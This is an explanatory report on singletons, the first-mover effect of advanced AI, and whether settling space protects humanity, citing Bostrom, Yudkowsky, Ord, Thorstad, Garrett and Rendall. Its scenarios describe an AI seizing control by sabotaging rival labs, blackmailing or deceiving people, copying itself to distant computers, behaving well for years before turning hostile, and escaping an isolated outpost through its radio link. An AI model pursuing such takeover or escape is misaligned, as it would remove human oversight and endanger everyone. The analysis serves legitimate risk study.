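# Whether the first advanced AI would rule alone, and whether settling space changes the odds of a good outcome

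## What a singleton is, and why distance between settlements might matter

A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level and no rival can overrule it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and used it to classify possible futures for humanity. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence have used the idea since, because an AI far more capable than anything around it is an obvious candidate. They disagree about whether such an AI would still rule alone if people or other machines had already settled Mars or other star systems.

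### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom defines a singleton as having two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. The United Nations has neither power, and an empire that taxes the whole planet but might lose a civil war lacks the first.

Many kinds of agency could meet both conditions. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine (one much cleverer than any human) and an "upload", a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those cultures together would also count. A moral code with no ruler behind it might count too. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour one another.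 Once enough people follow it and can check on one another, joining benefits even those who never believed in it, and the code spreads to everyone. If it is detailed enough to steer the behaviour of a whole world society, that society is a singleton. The encyclopedia entry on singletons at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

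A singleton can also contain any number of people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants may choose its policies. The term doesn't imply that the outcome is good or bad. A machine singleton might do little beyond keeping the peace and be almost undetectable in daily life. But *Singleton*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, notes that a singleton might also obliterate the civilisation it came from as soon as it took power.

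According to Bostrom, every singleton can solve global coordination problems. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows, and prevent the wasteful race to colonise space that the economist Robin Hanson has modelled. It could also restrain evolutionary pressures that might otherwise push a population towards a dreadful way of life. The drawback is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When a single state goes bad today, competitors overtake it, foreigners intervene, some of its people emigrate, and inventions and examples arrive from better-run places. A bad singleton would face none of these correctives, because they all depend on societies outside it.

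### Where space enters the definition

Much of the later dispute depends on two short remarks Bostrom makes about space. He says that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. He also says that many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were out of causal contact, meaning so far apart that nothing one did could ever affect another.

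Taken together, the remarks define the "world" in "world order" by reach, so a singleton has to be supreme over everything that could threaten it, however many planets that includes. Whether a settlement is an obstacle to a singleton therefore depends largely on whether it is *independent*. A Martian town is no obstacle to a singleton on Earth if Earth can shut off its air supply by remote command. A town that can feed, repair and defend itself may be an obstacle, but whether any town could do that against a superintelligent opponent is an empirical question that the definition doesn't settle.

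### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis is "more likely true than not". His main evidence is a historical trend towards larger units of organisation, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He expects technologies such as surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI to help a singleton form, while cryptography might make centralised control harder. A disaster could speed up the process, as two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Once formed, a singleton with good enough security technology might last for ever. Later writers call this sort of permanence *lock-in*, meaning that nobody can undo a state of affairs, such as who holds power or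 which values prevail.

The trend is some evidence for the hypothesis, but not much. It comes from one planet, where every unit that grew could send soldiers, ships or at least letters to the units it absorbed. It is hard to know how far the trend extends to communities so distant that radio signals take years to travel between them. The hypothesis also leaves open when a singleton would form and who would create it. Someone could accept it, expecting a slow merger by treaty over many centuries, and still think the first advanced AI is unlikely to seize sole control.

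### Decisive leads, and friendly and unfriendly AI

The quicker route is a technological breakthrough. An agency with a large enough lead in AI, or in molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with control over individual molecules), could use that lead to stop everyone else from catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other areas large enough to let its holder take control of the whole world.

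There is no clear historical example of a singleton. When Katja Grace (2014) raised the concept with an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*, one member suggested the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others replied that the Spaniards owed much to hostage-taking, diseases they had brought by accident, and the large numbers of local rebels who joined them. The same member also suggested the United States in its first year with the atomic bomb. Another replied that losing a few cities might not have defeated the Soviet Union, which had already survived the loss of a huge territory and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the United States as a whole could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have struggled to do so.

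A decisive strategic advantage is relative. According to the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world can also be much harder than destroying it. An AI could kill everyone on Earth without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage, if it perished in the attack. Settlements in space could make domination harder still, since a lead big enough to subdue one planet may not be enough to subdue that planet and forty distant colonies.

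If nobody gains such a lead, or nobody uses it, the result is a *multipolar world*, like today's, in which several AIs, states or groups hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest.

A *friendly AI* is an advanced AI whose goals lead to good outcomes for people and other beings that matter; an *unfriendly AI* is one whose goals do not. Much of the recent literature uses *aligned* and *misaligned* instead. An unfriendly AI need not be malicious; it only needs goals that leave too little room for anyone else's. A singleton could be an unfriendly AI, or a friendly one that prevents any unfriendly AI from arising later. If the first advanced AI becomes a singleton, whether the outcome is good depends almost entirely on whether that AI is friendly.

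Writers on the subject compare such uncertain futures by their *expected value*, which is found by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose the first advanced AI has a 60 per cent chance of being friendly, leading to a future worth 100 on some scale, and a 40 per cent chance of being unfriendly, leading to a future worth 0. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. This is an average over the two possible futures, neither of which is itself worth 60. If the bad future were full of suffering and therefore worth −100, the same chances would give 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20.

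Spreading civilisation out can change that figure only by changing how likely each outcome is or how good it would be.

### How far apart is far enough

In this report, a *settlement* is a self-sustaining community away from Earth, human or artificial. A research base that needs spare parts from Earth every two years does not qualify. *Space dispersal* is the spread of civilisation over many settlements that can act independently. Their independence depends a good deal on distance, because no signal or weapon can travel faster than light.

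Within the solar system, signal delays run from seconds to hours. According to NASA's *Space Communications*, a radio signal takes about four minutes to reach Mars when the planets are closest and about 24 when they are farthest apart, so an astronaut there would wait between eight and 48 minutes for an answer. That rules out conversation and steering a vehicle by hand from Earth, but Earth could still easily give orders, as empires once did with letters that took months. Gohd (2026), in *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone*, reported in November that signals now take a full 24 hours to reach the space probe Voyager 1, which is far beyond the planets.

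Between stars, communication delays grow to years. The website Space Odyssey Hub puts the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, at 4.246 light years, so a question sent there would get an answer eight and a half years later. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, much faster than any craft yet built, would take more than 42 years to get there. A settlement at that distance would have to run its own affairs from day to day. A ruler on Earth would hear of a revolt there four years late, but could eventually respond. Because settlements around neighbouring stars would still be in causal contact, Bostrom's allowance for many coexisting singletons does not cover them.

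Only the expansion of the universe creates the kind of separation he had in mind. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out how far away that separation begins. Space between groups of galaxies is stretching, and on the standard cosmological model the stretching accelerates until lengths double every 12 billion years. A light signal that leaves Earth today can therefore reach only galaxies that now lie within 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this region the *affectable universe*. It holds less than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe, and about three more galaxies leave it every year. The astrophysicist Tamara Davis (2025), in *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, explains that we see many galaxies beyond this boundary by light they gave off billions of years ago, but we will never see them as they are today.

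Gravity will hold the Milky Way and the other 54 galaxies of its Local Group together despite the expansion of the universe. In about 150 billion years, more than ten times the present age of the universe, even light will be unable to cross from the Local Group to its nearest neighbour. Ord calls the time before that point the *era of connection* and the time after it the *era of isolation*.

Regions of space that will eventually be unable to affect each other might still start out under copies of a single ruler, if that ruler sent its ships out first. A spacecraft that travelled more than about 8.2 billion light years from Earth, half the radius of the affectable universe, could never return or report back, but it could still carry its makers' goals with it and found a settlement.

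All these limits assume that dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration, keeps its strength, and that has recently come into doubt. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that the researchers behind a survey of almost 50 million galaxies announced in March 2025 that the acceleration seems to be dwindling. They put the odds of a fluke at one in 50,000. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans finds the result very convincing, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou says he is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. The dispute matters for permanent separation only if dark energy weakens enough to end the acceleration. According to Ord's analysis, the number of reachable galaxies stays finite as long as the expansion keeps accelerating at all. If the acceleration stopped for good, that limit would disappear, and distant civilisations might be able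 to meet.

### The question and three answers to it

Ord expects a civilisation with independent settlements across many stars and galaxies to be much more robust to disasters, just as a species outlives its individual members. But he also thinks that while the settlements remain in contact, a war or an ideology that starts in one can spread to others. These are *correlated risks*, dangers that are likely to strike the other settlements if they strike one. An advanced AI might be the most correlated risk if it could travel between settlements, or merely transmit a copy of itself to a computer in another one.

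There are at least three views on whether spreading out over many settlements changes the expected value of a future that contains advanced AI. One is that it changes little, because the first sufficiently advanced AI, friendly or unfriendly, would stop its rivals wherever they were and settle the outcome for everyone. Another is that dispersal protects people, because a disaster or a bad ruler in one place may not reach the others. A third is that dispersal adds danger, because independent settlements with no authority above them may threaten and fight one another.

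## The view that the first advanced AI settles the outcome everywhere

If the first advanced AI goes on to rule every place it can reach, the number of those places makes no difference to whether the future goes well. Writers have mostly defended this view in pieces, but the pieces fit together into an argument with five premises:

1. The first advanced AI gains a lead that no rival can match.
2. It has reason to stop rivals, whether it is friendly or unfriendly.
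3. It can reach and overcome every settlement.
4. It appears before any settlement has got beyond its reach.
5. Dispersal does not change the chance that this first AI is friendly.

The conclusion is that the future has the same expected value whether civilisation has one settlement or a thousand. To see why, let *p* be the chance that the first advanced AI is friendly, *F* the value of the future if it is, and *U* the value of the future if it isn't. Then

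expected value = *pF* + (1 − *p*)*U*

The number of settlements does not appear in the formula. Someone who thinks it matters could make *p* depend on it, but premise 5 rules that out. They could also add a third outcome, such as a future in which some settlements fall to an unfriendly AI and others survive, but premises 1 to 4 rule that out.

The derivation also assumes that *F* and *U* are the same however many settlements there are. A friendly AI with a thousand settlements would start with more people to look after than one with a single planet, but this changes *F* little, because *F* is the value of the whole future and nearly all of that comes after the AI takes charge. A friendly singleton that wanted a thousand settlements could build them, so starting with one would only delay it. An unfriendly singleton could dismantle any settlements it found, so their number need not change *U*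 either.

The formula begins when the first advanced AI arrives. Before then, an asteroid or a nuclear war might destroy a civilisation confined to Earth, but one with a self-sufficient city on Mars might survive. Someone could therefore accept all five premises and still want to build the city.

### First movers

Much of the argument comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Yudkowsky describes a *first-mover effect*, in which the outcome for all intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. For this effect to hold, the first AI past the threshold must be able to wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly. If it is friendly, it must be able to stop a hostile AI from arising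 or from harming people, or find some other way to keep them safe.

One of Yudkowsky's three examples of such a threshold is the point at which each improvement an AI makes to its own design leads, on average, to more than one further improvement. At an average of 0.9994, the process stops after about 1,700 improvements, but at 1.0006 it has no such limit. A tiny difference in ability could therefore let one AI become superintelligent within weeks while its nearest competitor remains stalled.

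In another example, one of two closely matched AIs works out how proteins fold three days before the other and builds molecular nanotechnology six hours before it, then uses that nanotechnology to disable the other's research. In the last example, the first AI to absorb the internet stops other AIs from accessing it and uses economic pressure, blackmail or persuasion to hold back their builders.

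A six-hour lead could be decisive in Yudkowsky's scenario because the AI thinks far faster than people do. A mind running at a million times human speed would get through a year of thought every 31 seconds, and more than 19,000 years in a week. He imagines it emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then paying somebody to mix the vials that come back, or tricking them into it. The proteins would act as crude machines for building better machines. After perhaps a week, the AI would have equipment that worked at its own pace, and could then "(potentially) rewrite the solar system unopposed", using Mars mostly as raw material.

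Yudkowsky admits that the details are guesswork and puts more weight on general reasons to expect sharp jumps in ability. For instance, the ancestors of modern humans became much more effective quite suddenly, although natural selection had been acting on their genes at a roughly steady rate. He also treats *Homo sapiens* as a first mover. Chimpanzees are close relatives, yet humans ended up with all the technology because they got there slightly earlier.

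The human example supports only part of the case. It shows that a small head start can put one species far ahead of others, but no single human or tribe took control when humans pulled ahead, and the human world has been multipolar ever since. If many copies or versions of an advanced AI crossed the threshold together, power might likewise remain divided among them.

In Yudkowsky's examples the competitors also share a planet, and the lead a first mover needs grows with distance. A six-hour lead is enough if the winner's machines can reach the other laboratory in less time than that. A rival on Mars would be months away by present-day rocket, although a signal that sabotaged its computers could arrive within half an hour. A rival at Proxima Centauri would have more than four years before even a signal reached it. The first-mover effect therefore extends to other stars only if the winner leads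 by years or decades, or if there are no independent AI projects there when the first one succeeds. Premise 4 can satisfy the second condition, because if nobody lives beyond the solar system when the first advanced AI appears, its lead over future settlers can grow indefinitely.

### Overtaking the settlers

In November 2012 Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, proposed a Mars colony of 80,000 people, at about $500,000 a ticket, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wanted* (2012). He has said that one of his main reasons for settling Mars is to help humanity survive. One reply is that if a company can get people to Mars, an AI much cleverer than the company's engineers can get there too, and more easily.

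The first AI would also have a motive. Even if it cared only about one green button on Earth, it would have a reason to deal with Mars early, because the Martians have computers and engineers and might one day build an AI that wanted the button's atoms for something else. The same reasoning applies to any goal that a rival could frustrate, so premise 2 doesn't require an AI that hates people or wants to rule for its own sake.

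Settlers might not escape an unfriendly AI even with a long head start. A machine needs no air or food, can withstand accelerations that would kill a human crew, and can copy itself faster than people can raise children. Suppose colonists leave Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, and a century later the AI sends probes after them at half the speed of light. The colonists are 10 light years away when the probes set off. The probes gain four-tenths of a light year every year and catch up after 25 years, 12.5 light years from Earth.

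If the colonists could travel at very nearly the speed of light, nothing could overtake them in flight. But they would have to stop to settle, and the probes would arrive some time later. Only settlers so far away that the expansion of the universe cut them off would be completely safe from pursuit.

An AI that could transmit a copy of itself would not need to send ships, and it might reach a settlement's computers before anyone on Earth noticed anything wrong.

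### Correlated risks and the warm scarf

The usual case for spreading out is statistical. Suppose each of ten settlements has an even chance of ruin over some period. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten are ruined is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If any disaster would strike all ten together, the chance is still 1 in 2, so the nine extra settlements add no safety.

Ord makes this distinction in *The Precipice* (2020), where he treats disease, war and tyranny as only partly correlated between planets. But he calls unaligned AI "almost completely correlated" and groups it with vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the nature of empty space that would destroy everything it spread through. He concludes that settling space would help with some risks but would not be enough to make humanity safe.

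Ord asserts the correlation in that passage without arguing for it, and Rendall (2024) disputes it in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. An AI that travels as a signal can spread only to places that have something to receive it, whereas vacuum collapse would destroy a settlement whatever its inhabitants did. Ord also qualifies the claim with "almost", and even a small chance that an AI disaster would miss one settlement gives that settlement some value as insurance.

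Others have put the point more bluntly. *Establishing a permanent off-Earth colony*, a page on Arbital, a website where users debated and rated claims, includes the claim that a colony would be "about as useful as a warm scarf" against the risk from AI. In a discussion reproduced there, Nathan Bouscal said he had heard no significant disagreement that a colony was more or less useless against that risk. He said the argument for a colony was that it helped with almost every other risk to humanity's survival. Robert Wiblin replied that, even for those other risks, critics thought something similar could be built on Earth for a fraction of the price.

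One contributor compared a colony to a spare computer server. An engineer can make a single server very reliable and still miss the fault that finally brings it down, so the best protection is a second one. This argument is strong for accidents, including those nobody has thought of. It is much weaker for an unfriendly AI, which would be more like an intruder who has taken over the first server and is looking for others.

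The agreement Bouscal reported is not strong evidence, because it came from a small circle of people who had read many of the same things. They were also considering a colony, which most of them seem to have pictured on Mars or the Moon, so we can infer little about what they would have thought of a thousand settlements around different stars.

### A friendly AI would guard every settlement

Most of these remarks are bad news for settlers, because they concern what an unfriendly AI would do. But the premises apply equally to a friendly AI, which could think as fast, build the same probes and send copies of itself just as far. It would stop rivals because an unfriendly AI built in any settlement would endanger the people it cares about, so it would have to keep watch wherever anybody might build one.

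Suppose *p* is 60 per cent. People in the thousandth settlement then have the same 60 per cent chance of a good future as people who stayed on Earth. The settlers wouldn't have to work out how to build a friendly AI themselves. As Yudkowsky puts it, somebody only has to get it right "in one place and one time", although they must do so on the first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. On this view, people who are worried about advanced AI should work on raising *p*, since founding a new settlement doesn't change it.

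This symmetry depends on protection being about as easy as attack. Yudkowsky describes a world where a single unfriendly AI can destroy humanity even when friendly AIs are defending it, and where no AI can prevent people from building more AIs. He compares this to dealing cards until the ace of clubs turns up. In such a world, an unfriendly first AI could decide the outcome for everyone, but a friendly one could not, because any later AI might be unfriendly. Extra settlements might also mean more people building AIs. Yudkowsky thinks this balance of abilities is unlikely but gives little reason for his confidence.

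The good half of the symmetry creates a difficulty for some critics of space settlement. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks how valuable it is to reduce *existential risk*, the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose its prospects. He starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of catastrophe, *r*. Humanity has a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving the first century, (1 − *r*)² of surviving two, and so on, so the expected value of all those centuries is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, but if it is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 999.

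Suppose people cut this century's risk by a tenth but cannot affect later centuries. In the model, they gain a tenth of the value of one century. Surprisingly, the gain is the same whether the risk was high or low to begin with. Preventing a disaster now has enormous value only under what Thorstad calls the *time of perils hypothesis*, which holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

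Space settlement is one possible way to end the time of perils, but Thorstad doubts that it could do so soon enough. He accepts that settlements would give good protection against asteroids and volcanoes. But he cites Ord's estimates that existential risk over the next century is about 1 in 6 from all causes and about 1 in 10,000 from natural disasters. Much of the difference comes from engineered diseases and misaligned AI. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take control of all life on Earth and then be thwarted by "a few stubborn Martian colonists".

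An objector can answer that an AI that could wipe out people on other planets could also, if it were friendly, cut existential risk drastically and so end the time of perils itself. In the simple model, a friendly singleton that reduced the risk from 20 per cent a century to 0.1 per cent would raise the value of the future from four centuries to 999. It seems inconsistent to cite the power of advanced AI when dismissing Martian colonies but ignore it when asking whether humanity will ever be safe.

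In a footnote, Thorstad mentions the possibility that AI will put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but he sets it aside because it raises questions too difficult to deal with in one paper. When a reader raised this possibility as an objection, he called it an important point and replied that much of the case for the enormous value of reducing existential risk might turn out to depend on views about AI. This is a fair limit for a paper, but it means that his doubts about the time of perils shouldn't move somebody who already believes that the first advanced AI will become a singleton. His doubts have more force for people who worry about several dangers at once. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next century at 10 per cent, and the combined chance of one from engineered diseases and other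 human causes, some of them unforeseen, at nearly as much.

### Where critics attack the argument

Critics have challenged all five premises. Premise 1 was the main subject of a long exchange of essays between Hanson and Yudkowsky, later collected as a book. Hanson doubted that one AI project would suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. But a sudden leap isn't the only way to get ahead. *How to make the future better* suggests that a country or company with a temporary lead could make it permanent by seizing unclaimed resources in the solar system, without fighting anyone.

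Premise 2 might fail for an AI with unusual goals. For example, an AI that cared only about what happens on Earth in the near future might ignore a colony that could not threaten it for decades. Some people object that an AI might also happen to ignore people dressed in green, yet nobody recommends green clothes as a defence. Unlike green clothes, distance would hinder an attacker, which would need time and material to reach Mars. But an AI that planned ahead would leave the colony alone only if the effort of reaching it were large compared with the danger the colony posed.

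Rendall's point about receivers challenges premise 3. So does the possibility that an AI could be dangerous without being especially competent. Killing everyone on Earth might take only one well-designed virus. A seriously flawed AI might manage that and then bungle an attack on Mars, or damage itself while trying to improve its own programming.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on when advanced AI arrives. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, whose views Thorstad discusses, argues that a civilisation spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a catastrophe approaching from another star system. Thorstad replies that humanity will not be spread out like that for many millennia. No self-sustaining settlement exists beyond Earth today, so premise 4 seems likely to hold if advanced AI arrives soon, and much less likely if it takes thousands of years.

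Some critics of premise 5 think a colony of carefully chosen people might build a safer AI than anyone on Earth would. Others think more settlements would create more chances for someone to build a dangerous one. Both views would make *p* depend on the number of settlements, but in opposite directions.

The argument needs all five premises, because if any one is false, the number of settlements could affect the expected value. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 per cent. The actual chance would be higher because the premises aren't independent, since an AI with an overwhelming lead on Earth would probably also be good at reaching other planets. A premise can also be nearly true. If an unfriendly AI would overcome 999 of every thousand settlements, building more would change the expected value,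 but perhaps by too little to justify the cost.

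## The view that settlements in space give protection

People who think settling space protects humanity offer three separate arguments. The first is that several worlds are harder to destroy than one. The second is that a few settlements might cut themselves off so thoroughly that an unfriendly AI never reached them. The third is that a well-chosen group of settlers might build a safer AI than anyone on Earth would. For people who mainly fear extinction, it would be enough for one settlement in a thousand to survive, because humanity would then survive too.

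### Spare worlds and a silent galaxy

The best-known recent version of the spare-worlds argument comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In sixty years, astronomers have found no radio transmissions, laser pulses or giant structures from any other civilisation. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) describes Robin Hanson's conclusion that there must be a *Great Filter*, one or more very unlikely steps on the way to a civilisation that spans the galaxy. The filter may lie in our past, if life hardly ever starts, or in our future, if technological species reliably destroy themselves. Finding traces of ancient life on Mars would therefore be bad news, because it would suggest that life starts easily and make it more likely that the filter is still ahead of us.

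In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) suggests that AI may be that filter. Rival groups might hand weapons and defence decisions to AI systems, which could escalate a conflict into nuclear war faster than anyone intended. Or a superintelligent AI might see its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and release an engineered virus to kill them. Garrett expects the disaster to strike before a species has settled a second planet, because AI improves through computation, while space travel is constrained by energy, materials and a harsh environment. He therefore estimates that a technical civilisation typically lasts 100 to 200 years.

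Garrett compares this figure with the silence using the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are transmitting at any one time:

*N* = *R*\* × *f*p × *n*e × *f*l × *f*i × *f*t × *L*

The first three terms are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, and the number of suitable planets around each such star. Garrett puts their product at about 0.1. The next three are the fractions of those planets on which life, then intelligence, then advanced technology appears, and he optimistically puts their product at 0.1 too. *L* is the number of years a civilisation transmits. So *N* is about 0.01 × *L*, and if *L* is 100 to 200 years, the galaxy contains one or two transmitting civilisations. If we are one of them, it is not surprising that we have heard from no others.

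This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has measured *L*. Garrett gets his value by assuming that AI disasters come before settlement, then shows that the result is consistent with the lack of detected signals, but many other values would be too. He notes that biologists suggest figures for the middle terms that are many orders of magnitude lower than 0.1. If the product of those terms were one in a million, each civilisation could last ten million years and there would still be only one in the galaxy at a time.

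Garrett himself notes that an AI that outlived its makers ought to be very good at travelling between the stars, yet we don't see any. This is a further difficulty, and it bears directly on whether the first advanced AI would rule everywhere. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) raises the same problem for spacecraft that can build copies of themselves from material they find. If the filter comes after a species has learned to make such probes, the probes can keep spreading without the species, and the filter no longer explains why we see nothing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) answers Garrett along similar lines, but suggests that an advanced civilisation might expand quietly by sending out small probes and archives.

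Garrett avoids this problem by supposing that the machines perish along with the people, so his AI is very different from a singleton. It kills everyone on its home planet and then breaks down, perhaps without launching a rocket, and a second inhabited planet would be excellent protection against it. An AI that could overcome every settlement would be more likely to leave signs that astronomers could detect. The absence of such signs might therefore count slightly against the idea that civilisations often produce AIs of that kind, though it would show very little if civilisations are extremely rare.

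Garrett thinks that if an AI disaster struck one of several inhabited worlds, the others could survive and immediately learn from the failure. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, estimates that for disasters confined to one world, a second world facing the same yearly risk would at least halve the risk to humanity as a whole. But the post lists malevolent AI among the dangers that would probably strike both worlds. For these, it claims only that dispersal would improve the odds of survival and give people more time to respond.

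The learning argument depends on the colony having time to respond. In the comments on an essay by Nick D and Rob S (2019), in *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, readers debated how much time it would have. One of them, John Schilling, guessed that computers on Mars would be six months to two years behind those on Earth. The Martians could then watch what the first powerful AI did on Earth before they had a machine able to run it. Another reader doubted that a colony would stay so detached from Earth, or go without AI once Earth had it. Schilling's delay would help a great deal if the AI turned against people at once, but much less if it behaved well for three years, until copies of it were running the air supply on Mars.

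Garrett also suggests that researchers could use isolated outposts to study advanced AI without putting everyone at risk. This only works if the AI can't escape, and a radio link for reporting results to Earth could give it a way out. In any case, he expects superintelligence to arrive well before any lasting settlement. His most urgent recommendation is to regulate AI, although he thinks regulation will be very difficult and perhaps impossible.

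### Settlements that cut themselves off

A settlement on another world offers little protection if an AI that ruins Earth can transmit itself there. Ord thought this would nearly always happen, but Matthew Rendall, in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, expects some settlers to refuse to receive the signal. He thinks certain groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or explicitly to preserve humanity. Many of them would want to cut off communication, partly for fear of such an AI, and would work hard to enforce the ban.

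He admits that the ban wouldn't stop everyone. Some people under twentieth-century dictatorships managed to hear foreign broadcasts, and a superintelligence might be very good at tempting people to listen. So he suggests that some settlements would use their own superintelligent AI to keep signals out. Others might renounce modern technology, or lose it in a catastrophe, and survive for a long time in Neolithic conditions, with no computers on which a hostile program could run.

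Rendall's argument requires only a minority of settlements to succeed. If a hundred settlements cut themselves off and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping the AI, the probability that at least one escaped would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because an AI that had worked out how to find or fool one hidden settlement would have learned something about how to find or fool the rest.

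Both of his methods also have drawbacks. Each settlement guarded by its own superintelligence would have to make sure that its AI is friendly, a problem that somebody would have to solve only once under a singleton. Renouncing technology is hardly an option on Mars, where people would suffocate without machines. One commenter on Rendall's post pointed out that living on another planet probably takes technology at least as good as ours. The Neolithic version would need a planet with breathable air, and astronomers have not found one.

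Another commenter asked why an AI that wanted to kill everyone would need a receiver at all, arguing that it could hunt the settlers down with an automated probe, which is far easier to send over a long distance than a human colony. Rendall replied that only somebody with "a strange set of motives" would go out of their way to wipe out hermits on the far side of the solar system. He added that distance would favour the defenders, because settlers who spotted the probe in time could prepare for it. He conceded that settlers who had gone back to pre-modern life would not have this advantage, since they could not see the probe coming.

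The commenter wasn't persuaded that settlements in space would give protection. A present-day spacecraft can get to Pluto in about ten years, and a colony there would be much more fragile than life on Earth. The commenter also questioned why an AI would bother to kill the Sentinelese, an isolated people on an island in the Bay of Bengal. One possible reason is that it wants to turn all available matter into computers, but then it would have the same reason to attack Pluto.

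The point about the Sentinelese is the stronger objection. If an AI would leave harmless and remote people alone, some people would probably survive on Earth, and nobody would need to move to Pluto to be safe. If it would not, being unimportant won't protect the settlers, and they have to rely on distance and defences. Moving away helps against an AI that would kill everyone on Earth but not cross space to reach settlers, perhaps because it cared only about Earth or because it broke down first. Such AIs, including the one Garrett describes, are possible, but they are only some of the possible unfriendly AIs.

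Survival in hiding would also be worth less than Rendall suggests if the AI were still around. He says a few surviving settlements would be enough for a "big long-term future". That would be true if the AI had destroyed itself, because the survivors could eventually spread out again. But a settlement that has to stay unnoticed can't expand to many other worlds, and the AI may already have taken them.

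### Better builders

Unlike the two previous arguments, Eric Bruylant's concerns whether the first advanced AI would be friendly. He thought a colony might make that more likely by changing who built the AI and how carefully. He was responding to the claim on Arbital that a colony would be about as useful against AI as a warm scarf, and he agreed that it would offer "essentially no protection" from an unfriendly AI.

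Bruylant believed that technical progress and the ability to coordinate both depend on how many outstanding people work close together under reasonably good incentives. He thought a Mars colony would be unusually good at bringing such people together. The price of a ticket, then about half a million dollars, would filter the applicants, the founders could design their institutions from scratch, and outsiders would find it hard to dilute the group later. He argued that people who had gone through this together would be more likely to agree on safety than teams on Earth, and that if AI took long enough to arrive, the colony would have a good chance of building the first one able to improve itself repeatedly.

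This argument is compatible with the first advanced AI ruling everywhere. It contradicts only the premise that dispersal leaves the chance of a friendly AI unchanged. Suppose that an AI has a 60 per cent chance of being friendly if built on Earth and an 80 per cent chance if built in the colony. If the colony has a 5 per cent chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a friendly AI is 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 80, or 61 per cent. That gain of one percentage point would be well worth having, because the whole future depends on whether the AI is friendly. But the gain disappears if the colony has no real chance of being first, and it becomes a loss if the colonists are less careful than people on Earth.

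The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also thought the scarf comparison was too harsh. He didn't expect a colony to reduce the risk from AI directly, but thought that over the long term colonies would tend to improve institutions, as he believed European colonisation of North America had done. But that colonisation also produced slave plantations and destroyed many of the societies already there, so new institutions designed far from home are not reliably better.

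Bruylant did not want anyone to fund a colony for this purpose. He was about 96 per cent confident that there were much better ways to reduce the risk from AI, and about 77 per cent confident that colonies were unlikely to be well enough established in time. An early outpost would be no use for directing AI research. His argument depended on a self-sustaining civilisation of perhaps a million people, many of them brilliant.

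Others on the page suggested that a group could get most of the same benefits by moving to another country. The reply was that relocating on Earth would select people differently and probably wouldn't capture all the gains. But the group could move this year, and its members could go home if the experiment went badly. Although the group would be trying to avoid other researchers' mistakes, it would still have ordinary access to those researchers, as well as to food, air and computer chips.

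It is also doubtful that the voyage would select the right people. Those best at designing AI may not want to go to Mars, and Musk reportedly said that he wouldn't go until the trip was very safe. *The goodness of being multi-planetary* predicts that the settlers would be "the most risk-taking and driven" people, rather than the best and brightest. A taste for risk is useful on a frontier but ill-suited to building a superintelligence, which the settlers may get only one attempt at. A colony short of workers would also be under strong pressure to automate quickly.

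### The same protection on Earth

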